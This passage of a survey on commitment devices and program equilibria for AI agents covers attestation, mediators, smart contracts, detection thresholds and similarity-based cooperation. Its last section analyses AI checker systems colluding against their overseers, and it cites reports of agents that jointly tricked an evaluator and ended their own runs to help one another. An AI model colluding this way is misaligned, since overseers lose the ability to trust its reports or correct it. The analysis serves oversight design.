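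If the agents split the gain of 60 equally, the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30. In general, the inventor's share is (1 + α)/2, where α is the fraction of the value that the inventor could earn alone, here 0.4. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if the agents serve their owners faithfully and the hardware is secure enough. After the sale, nothing in the arrangement stops the investor from passing the invention on.

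"Secure enough" depends on what the secret is worth. Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting it among machines from different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to read it. Each colluding provider would gain V/k from stealing a secret worth V, or pay a penalty C if the theft came to light. If each provider has an independent probability p of exposure, stealing doesn't pay as long as

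V ≤ k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a penalty of 10 million and p = 0.5, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to 10 million, and a group of three can protect one worth 210 million. With p = 0.1, three providers can protect a secret worth only about 11 million. An inventor with something more valuable can disclose part of it. Stephenson and colleagues expect tampering to leave traces, and this is the assumption that the attacks in the previous section most call into question. The providers also have to be independent in practice, because an attacker with physical access to all the machines would need no accomplices.

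The agents will also make mistakes. In one example, inventions are worth between 0 and 1, and the investor's agent sometimes offers too much or too little. The investor's expected gain disappears once the errors reach 0.4 without a budget, or 0.6 with one. Like the trading program's price limits, the budget works without anyone understanding the network.

A cryptographic proof could show that an invention has some property without revealing how it works. But the investor would have to know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who learns that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, expects a forklift and receives an elephant. The proof can also reveal too much, because rivals benefit from knowing that something is possible.

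*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether language models would use this protection. Ten models each played an inventor's agent answering an investor's question, with ten inventions and five runs of each case. Another model scored how much each answer disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

| What the model was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure hardware | 0.30 |
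| It is secure hardware | 0.45 |
| It is secure hardware, and the attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| It is secure hardware, but the attestation check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but a successful check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o and two other models disclosed less. On average, the unsupported claim had a larger effect than the successful check that followed it, although the check should matter more to an agent with a secret to protect.

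A commitment program could take part of this decision away from the model by checking the attestation itself and withholding the invention from the model until the check passes. That would prevent a model that accepts bad attestations from disclosing the invention too early, but it wouldn't make a model disclose the invention if it tends to withhold it. Bottazzi and Park ran the test on ordinary machines with simulated checks, partly because nobody outside a real sealed environment could have read the answers to score them. They also report that models playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under these rules.

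### Mediators and arbitrators

*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies mediators that play by a public rule for anyone who delegates to them. Neither player has to check the other's machine, and the mediator needs only a list of who has delegated. The mediators that language models designed for Tewolde and colleagues are similar.

According to Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in any symmetric game, some mediator achieves the highest possible total payoff and gives no player a reason to withdraw alone. Groups are harder to deter, as an example in Peleg and Procaccia's *Mediators and Truthful Voting* (2020) shows. Five voters choose among four options, and the option with the most votes wins. Two voters like option A best. The other three like it least, but each has a different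 favourite. If all vote honestly, A wins with two votes. A mediator can deter any single voter from leaving by having the other four vote for that voter's least favourite option. But if A's three opponents leave together and all vote for B, B wins because the mediator has only two votes left.

Ivanov and colleagues replace the mediator's written rule with a neural network that they train alongside the players. When the researchers trained it only to maximise the total payoff, players sometimes refused to delegate, either because its objective conflicted with theirs or because they could exploit the players who delegated. Adding training constraints that took the players' incentives into account addressed this. A trained mediator can handle games that are too complicated for a written rule, but the players then have to rely on another network they can't read.

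A mediator may not follow its rule even if everyone can read it. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that a mediator who vouches for agents' private parameters could take bribes to misreport them, because no single agent could prove the fraud. They also mention auctions in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60, but an auctioneer who sees the bids first can add a fake one of 99 and collect 39 more.

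Leskelä considers an arbitrator with less power, which judges whether agents intend to keep their commitments but doesn't punish those who break them. AI developers could set it up, or several agents of similar ability could build it together and watch each other for attempts to bias it. It would need far more computing power than the agents it judges, because it would have to interpret networks that they can't interpret themselves. It would probably also have to check each agent's history for inconsistent behaviour. As the agents improved, the arbitrator would have to grow with them, and it could use more resources than agents gained from the deals it made possible. Leskelä thinks the total use of resources might still be acceptable if agents needed the arbitrator only during an early, unstable period.

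Commitment programs would give the arbitrator much less to do. An ordinary auditor could confirm that ten readable lines of code control a refund account, without judging anyone's intentions.

### Contracts on a public ledger

On a public ledger, many computers keep the same records and run the same programs, so corrupting one machine has no effect. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) points out that anyone can inspect a smart contract's state at any time. The contract is also self-executing, meaning the network runs it even if its author no longer wants it to. The ledger stores compiled code, so the author must also publish source code that others can match to it.

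A smart contract can move only the assets it holds. If the trading agent's owner deposits 1,000 in a contract, the contract can pay refunds from that deposit, but it can't ship an item or take money from the owner's bank account. In an example from *The Agent Economy* (2026), one agent deposits a payment and hires another to carry out a computation. The contract releases the money when it receives a valid cryptographic proof that the work is complete, but no similar proof exists to show that a parcel arrived undamaged.

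A neural network's answer normally has to come from outside the ledger too. The computers that maintain the ledger repeat each contract's calculations, which would take far too much computation for a large network. The network therefore runs elsewhere, and an outside source, called an oracle, sends its answer to the contract. The contract can check who signed the answer, but not whether the network produced it.

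Sun and colleagues describe two remedies. The sender can prove that the network produced the answer, or the contract can accept the answer and penalise the sender if someone later shows it to be false. In 2023, producing a proof took 10 to 20 times as long as running a network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Most systems used penalties, which fail when the sender earns more from a single lie than it loses to the penalty. Even a valid proof is little help if the network's input was a photo of the wrong parcel. Written limits like those in the trading program still help, because they apply whatever the oracle reports.

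Ledgers also offer little privacy. Sun and colleagues describe how the operators who sequence transactions can see them in advance and profit from them. Suppose an agent offers to pay up to 60 for an asset that now costs 50. An operator can buy it first and resell it to the agent for 60. Agents can make this harder by publishing only a fingerprint of an order and revealing the order once its place in the sequence is fixed. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest smart contracts that keep data private as another way to implement their disclosure rules.

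### Contracts that make threats credible

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show that smart contracts can also help a player exploit others. They model a contract as a cut in the tree of possible moves that removes some of the contract owner's later options. This lets the owner commit to an action that would be irrational when the time came.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates this with a player who can keep a coin or give it to an opponent. The opponent can then trigger a nuclear war that would destroy both. Normally the owner keeps the coin, because the opponent would gain nothing from a war. But if the opponent first deploys a contract that starts the war unless the owner gives up the coin, the owner does better by handing it over. A real contract would need control of the weapons, but contracts can make smaller threats, such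 as withholding a digital file.

The order of deployment matters, because the threat would be useless if the coin's owner had already deployed a contract never to give it away. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach note that the chance to deploy first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy an empty contract. When a second player also has a contract, the first player's contract can depend on its contents and punish the second player for choosing the wrong one. Two agents may therefore race to commit before they have thought through the consequences.

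Working out the result of the contracts can also be very hard. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give an efficient method for two contracts when all moves are visible. With an unlimited number of contracts, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = PSPACE.

Leskelä's arbitrator would be less useful to an extortionist than a public ledger. If a threat becomes credible only after the target takes part in a burdensome process to verify it, the target can refuse to take part. On a ledger, the extortionist can make the threat public and binding without the target's help.

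### What AI agents use today

AI agents already make payments on public ledgers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes x402, a system presented by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. It lets agents pay for data and digital services over the web with stablecoins, which track the value of an ordinary currency. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that an agent's ability to pay doesn't ensure that the payment matches what its owner authorised or that the service arrives.

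Escrow is closer to a commitment program. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agent Commerce Protocol, in which a contract holds the customer's money while another agent does the work. An evaluator may check the result before the contract releases the payment. If that evaluator is a neural network, both sides need to trust its judgement, much as players trust a mediator.

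Xiong and colleagues mainly studied ERC-8004, a standard that helps agents decide whether to trust strangers. It launched in January 2026 and had more than 170,000 registered agents on three ledgers by mid-May. Only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the ledger, had a valid registration file and at least one working service. The standard also includes public reviews, but between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of belonging to coordinated groups of fake accounts, and posting a review typically cost less than six cents.

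The standard also includes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, using repeated runs, cryptographic proofs or attestation from secure hardware. The registry is the part that could help a counterpart rely on a commitment program, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on any of the three ledgers.

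## How reliable must the check be for cooperation to survive?

Any check on a declared program will sometimes give the wrong answer, because attackers can forge attestations and mediators can take bribes. Cooperation can survive a surprisingly poor check, but only under certain conditions.

### A first calculation

Suppose Row declares the exact-copy program but runs one that always defects. Column's check catches this with probability d, and Column's program then defects too. With the payoffs from the first section, Row gets 1 if the check catches it and 5 if it doesn't, for an average of

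5(1 − d) + d = 5 − 4d.

An honest Row gets 3, so it has no incentive to cheat if 5 − 4d ≤ 3, which means d ≥ 1/2. A check can deter cheating even if it misses almost half of all cheats.

The check may also raise false alarms. Suppose it wrongly flags an honest Row with probability f, and both players then defect and get 1. Honesty now earns 3(1 − f) + f = 3 − 2f on average, and the condition becomes

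d ≥ (1 + f)/2.

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the check must catch at least 55% of cheats. For other payoffs, using T, R and P as in the first section, the condition is

d ≥ [(T − R) + f(R − P)] / (T − P).

The more an agent can gain by cheating, the more reliable the check must be. If successful cheating earned 50 instead of 5, the check would have to catch about 96% of cheats, even with no false alarms.

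Several assumptions keep this calculation simple:

- An honest Row learns about a false alarm in time to defect as well. If it doesn't, it gets 0 instead of 1, and the check must catch 57.5% of cheats when f is 10%.
- Row gets only one attempt. If it could try three times, and the check's errors were independent, d would have to be at least 79%, because d³ must be at least 1/2.
- The check is equally likely to catch every cheat. In reality, someone who can forge an attestation may pass every time, even if the check catches nearly everyone else.
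- Row loses nothing except the chance to cooperate. If it also lost a deposit of 4, catching a quarter of cheats would be enough, although an honest Row would then risk its deposit on every false alarm.

The threshold is also only about deterrence. If Row cheats anyway, perhaps because it misjudged its chances of being caught, Column still gets 0 whenever the check misses the cheating.

Finally, the calculation assumes that Column acts on warnings. But if the check deters all cheating, every warning is a false alarm, so Column may ignore them all. Economists have found that this kind of reasoning can destroy a commitment.

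### When others see a commitment imperfectly

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) studies a first mover whose action the second mover sees imperfectly. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) sets out Bagwell's example, which one can read as a story about two firms. The leader can expand or hold its output steady, and the follower can retreat or stay. The leader's payoff is listed first.

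| | Follower retreats | Follower stays |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader holds, since holding earns it 1 more than expanding whatever the follower does. The follower therefore stays, and each firm gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees its move, the leader does better by expanding, because the follower then retreats and the leader gets 5.

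Now suppose the follower misreads the leader's move 1% of the time. If the follower were certain that the leader would expand, it would dismiss any sign of holding as a misreading and retreat anyway. But if the follower always retreats, the leader gets 6 by holding, so it wouldn't expand. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, where neither firm randomises, the leader holds and the follower stays, so a 1% error rate removes the whole advantage of moving first.

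van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out mixed strategies. If ε is the chance of a misreading, the example also has an equilibrium in which the leader expands with probability 1 − ε. The follower always retreats when it sees an expansion, and when it sees the leader hold, it retreats with probability

(1 − 4ε) / (2 − 4ε).

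With ε at 1%, the leader expands 99% of the time, the follower retreats after 49% of apparent holds, and the leader averages about 4.99. The follower has a reason to heed the signal because the leader occasionally holds. Turocy's calculations show that such an equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger extended the reply to more players in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996). Leaving aside games with special coincidences in their payoffs, they found that small amounts of noise always approximately preserve at least one of the outcomes that backward reasoning predicts under perfect observation.

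That still leaves several equilibria, and it isn't obvious which one players would reach. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had economics students play a similar game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. With 1% noise, the number of leaders who made the committing move rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. These results favour van Damme and Hurkens. In Schlag's (2001) theoretical analysis, however, almost all the evolutionary and learning processes allow the equilibrium in which the leader has no advantage.

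Katz studied the extreme case, in which outsiders can't see a delegate's contract at all. His result that such contracts add no commitment holds only if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of motivating a delegate and that the principal and delegate value income and effort in the same way. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, a contract written only to motivate a manager or share risk may also commit the manager. Similarly, buyers might expect a seller to cap its network's prices just to guard against the network's mistakes, and could then rely on that cap without seeing it.

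Expectations can also support a hidden contract that the parties can't renegotiate. Gerratana and Koçkesen report later results that show this for games in which one player moves first. In their example of the seller who arranges a payment for refusing low offers, both the high and the low offer are then equilibrium outcomes, so the seller can't rely on getting the high one.

### How conditional programs differ

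In Bagwell's model, the leader commits to an action but the follower doesn't commit to a response, so the follower can ignore a signal that contradicts what it already believes. A conditional program can't ignore a warning once it is running, because its text makes it defect whatever its owner believes.

The owner could still submit a program that ignores warnings, but has no reason to in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting earns more than cooperating against any given action. Two conditional programs can therefore form a pure equilibrium even if their checks miss many cheats, whereas an error rate of 1% was enough to rule out commitment in Bagwell's pure equilibrium.

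Column's owner may instead be tempted to make the check too suspicious. If Column's program wrongly flags an honest Row and Row doesn't find out in time, Column defects and gets 5 rather than 3. Row therefore needs to verify how Column's check works as well as what Column does after it. Announcing every warning before anyone acts removes this gain, since both players then defect and get 1.

Trade is different because a seller who refuses a buyer after a warning also gives up its own profit. If nearly all buyers are honest, the seller earns more by ignoring warnings, and buyers who realise this have less reason to stay honest. A program that always refuses after a warning can deter cheating, but only if buyers can see that it will refuse. This is another unconditional commitment that others must observe, so Bagwell's problem can arise again.

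Conditional rules don't always require detailed information about the other player's rule. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (Wärneryd, 2014) studies two-player games in which each player sees only which broad class the other's rule belongs to. With suitable classes, equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any feasible and individually rational payoffs. For example, a buyer might need to know only that a seller's program belongs to the class "never charges a listed buyer more than 60". But players in these games always see the correct class, and a real check may report the wrong one.

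### Paying to check

Even a perfect check has no effect if nobody uses it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader's action even slightly reduces the follower's payoff, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were invisible. It also finds that commitment regains its value if players are somewhat less than fully rational.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, reach a more hopeful result for a trust game. Alice can let an AI from the company Bobble manage her $100,000 savings. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Alice can also walk away, in which case neither gains or loses anything. Without a check, she walks away in every equilibrium.

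Suppose Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sealed test and learn exactly what it will do. In the new equilibrium, Alice runs the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without testing, while Bobble instructs its AI to defect 7% of the time.

Neither Alice nor Bobble can do better by switching strategy. Bobble gets $25,000 if it cooperates and averages the same if it defects, because defection succeeds one time in six. Alice averages $16,250 whether she trusts blindly (0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25, in thousands of dollars) or simulates (0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25). The detection formula gives the same rate of checking, (150 − 25)/(150 − 0) = 5/6.

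In this equilibrium, Alice pays for a check that mostly finds Bobble honest, because Bobble cheats just often enough to make the simulation worth its price. If the price falls to $1,000, Alice still simulates five times out of six, but Bobble cheats only 1% of the time and Alice's average gain rises to $23,750. Above $20,000, the simulation costs too much to help, so Alice walks away. At any lower price, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice walks away because she expects Bobble to cheat often.

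Kovařík and colleagues prove that when a lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation can benefit both sides if it is easy enough. In other games it can harm both. For example, two people could start a successful business together, with one of them choosing a password to protect the savings. If the other could easily simulate that choice, they would steal the money, so the business never starts. This is another reason to keep private information out of the code that an agent shares.

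The model assumes that the simulated program is the one that will really run, that the simulation reveals the program's exact action, including the result of any random choice, and that the AI can't tell a simulation from reality.

### Cooperation from a similarity score

Agents can sometimes cooperate without reading or simulating each other at all. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each agent sees only a number that measures how different the two agents' policies are. The basic example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting alone pays 4 and the other payoffs are the usual 3, 1 and 0. Each player i submits a threshold θᵢ, and its agent cooperates if the difference it sees is at most θᵢ. That difference is

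|θ₁ − θ₂| + noise,

where the noise is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

If both players submit a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate and get 3. If player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, the true difference becomes 0.1, so player 1's agent cooperates 80% of the time and player 2's agent cooperates 90% of the time. Player 1 gains 0.2 from its own defections but loses 0.3 from player 2's, so it gets 2.9. Cooperation is therefore a pure equilibrium despite the noise, because even a slightly different policy makes the other agent more likely to defect.

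The paper proves that a suitable measure of difference can sustain every individually rational outcome. In a class of symmetric games that includes this one, the best equilibrium under more natural measures gives both players the same payoff. Players can therefore agree on an outcome more easily than in ordinary program games, where many unequal outcomes are also equilibria.

Neural networks could learn such policies, but they needed pretraining. In a more complex version of the dilemma, mutual cooperation was worth −1 and mutual defection −5. When two networks trained only against each other, all 26 runs ended in defection or something close to it. When each network first trained to do well against copies of itself and against randomly generated opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff was about −2.77.

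The agents here don't need readable programs, but someone must supply a truthful score. The score must also reflect the decision being made, because two networks could give the same answers to thousands of trivia questions and still treat a business partner differently.

Language models often overlook this. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a similarity score before a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and never at higher scores.

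In a further test, five of the models were told that some scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated these scores as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A cheat could therefore win some models' cooperation with an invented number. A commitment program could prevent this by checking where the score came from before passing it to the model.

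Kundu and colleagues describe the models' reasoning with a number b, the probability that the counterpart will make the same switch as the agent. An agent that considers defecting therefore expects a payoff of 5(1 − b) + b. Cooperating is at least as good when b ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for detection. Unlike d, which describes a counterpart that reacts to cheating, b describes one that merely tends to think like the agent. Many decision theorists hold that an agent should consider only what its choice causes. On this view, it should defect however similar its counterpart is.

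### How much must agents know about each other?

Duclaux and colleagues study cases between full transparency and none. Each program receives a list of the programs its counterpart might be running, with a probability for each. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, called its caution. At α = 0.8, a program may cooperate despite a 20% chance that it is facing a program it would normally defect against. A version of DUPOC that follows this rule can therefore lose to a cheat, unlike the original.

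They prove that some information about the other player doesn't help sustain cooperation. If each player can always switch to a program that takes any action the player chooses, without changing what the other player sees, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Learning which company built an agent therefore doesn't help if the company could just as easily have built one that cheats. Tests don't help either if an agent can tell them apart from real interactions, because it can behave well in the tests and cheat otherwise.

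The experiments used eight programs and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the information removes. When caution was 0.8 and the information was based on how programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

| Caution | Transparency needed, information about behaviour | Transparency needed, information about code |
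|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures measure how much of the uncertainty about which of eight programs is running has been removed, so 14% doesn't mean that 14% of cheats are caught. Another set of programs could give other thresholds. Some of the match-ups also depend on the unsolved problem in logic mentioned earlier. If the answer turns out the other way, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

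### Collusion against overseers

Cooperation between agents can be bad for everyone else. AI developers often have one system check another's work, or have two systems criticise each other's answers. If each system gains by reporting the other but both do better when neither reports, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperation" means collusion against their overseers. Duclaux and colleagues warn that greater transparency would help them collude. They cite reports from 2026 of AI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator, including some that ended their own runs to get information for others.

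A high detection threshold now favours the overseer. Suppose the payoff for reporting alone rises from 5 to 9. Each system will then stay silent only if it expects its partner to detect a planned report with a probability of at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 75%. The overseer can also limit what the systems learn about each other. Using copies of one model for both roles may be risky because each copy may already know a lot about the other, and Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

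Companies could collude in the same way. The two firms from the section on delegation each produce 10 units and earn 100. If their programs committed each firm to produce 7.5 units as long as the other did the same, each would earn 112.5, and customers would pay 5 more per unit. If the programs were public, a competition authority could at least read this rule. If two networks instead restricted output because of a high similarity score, the authority would have no written agreement to find.
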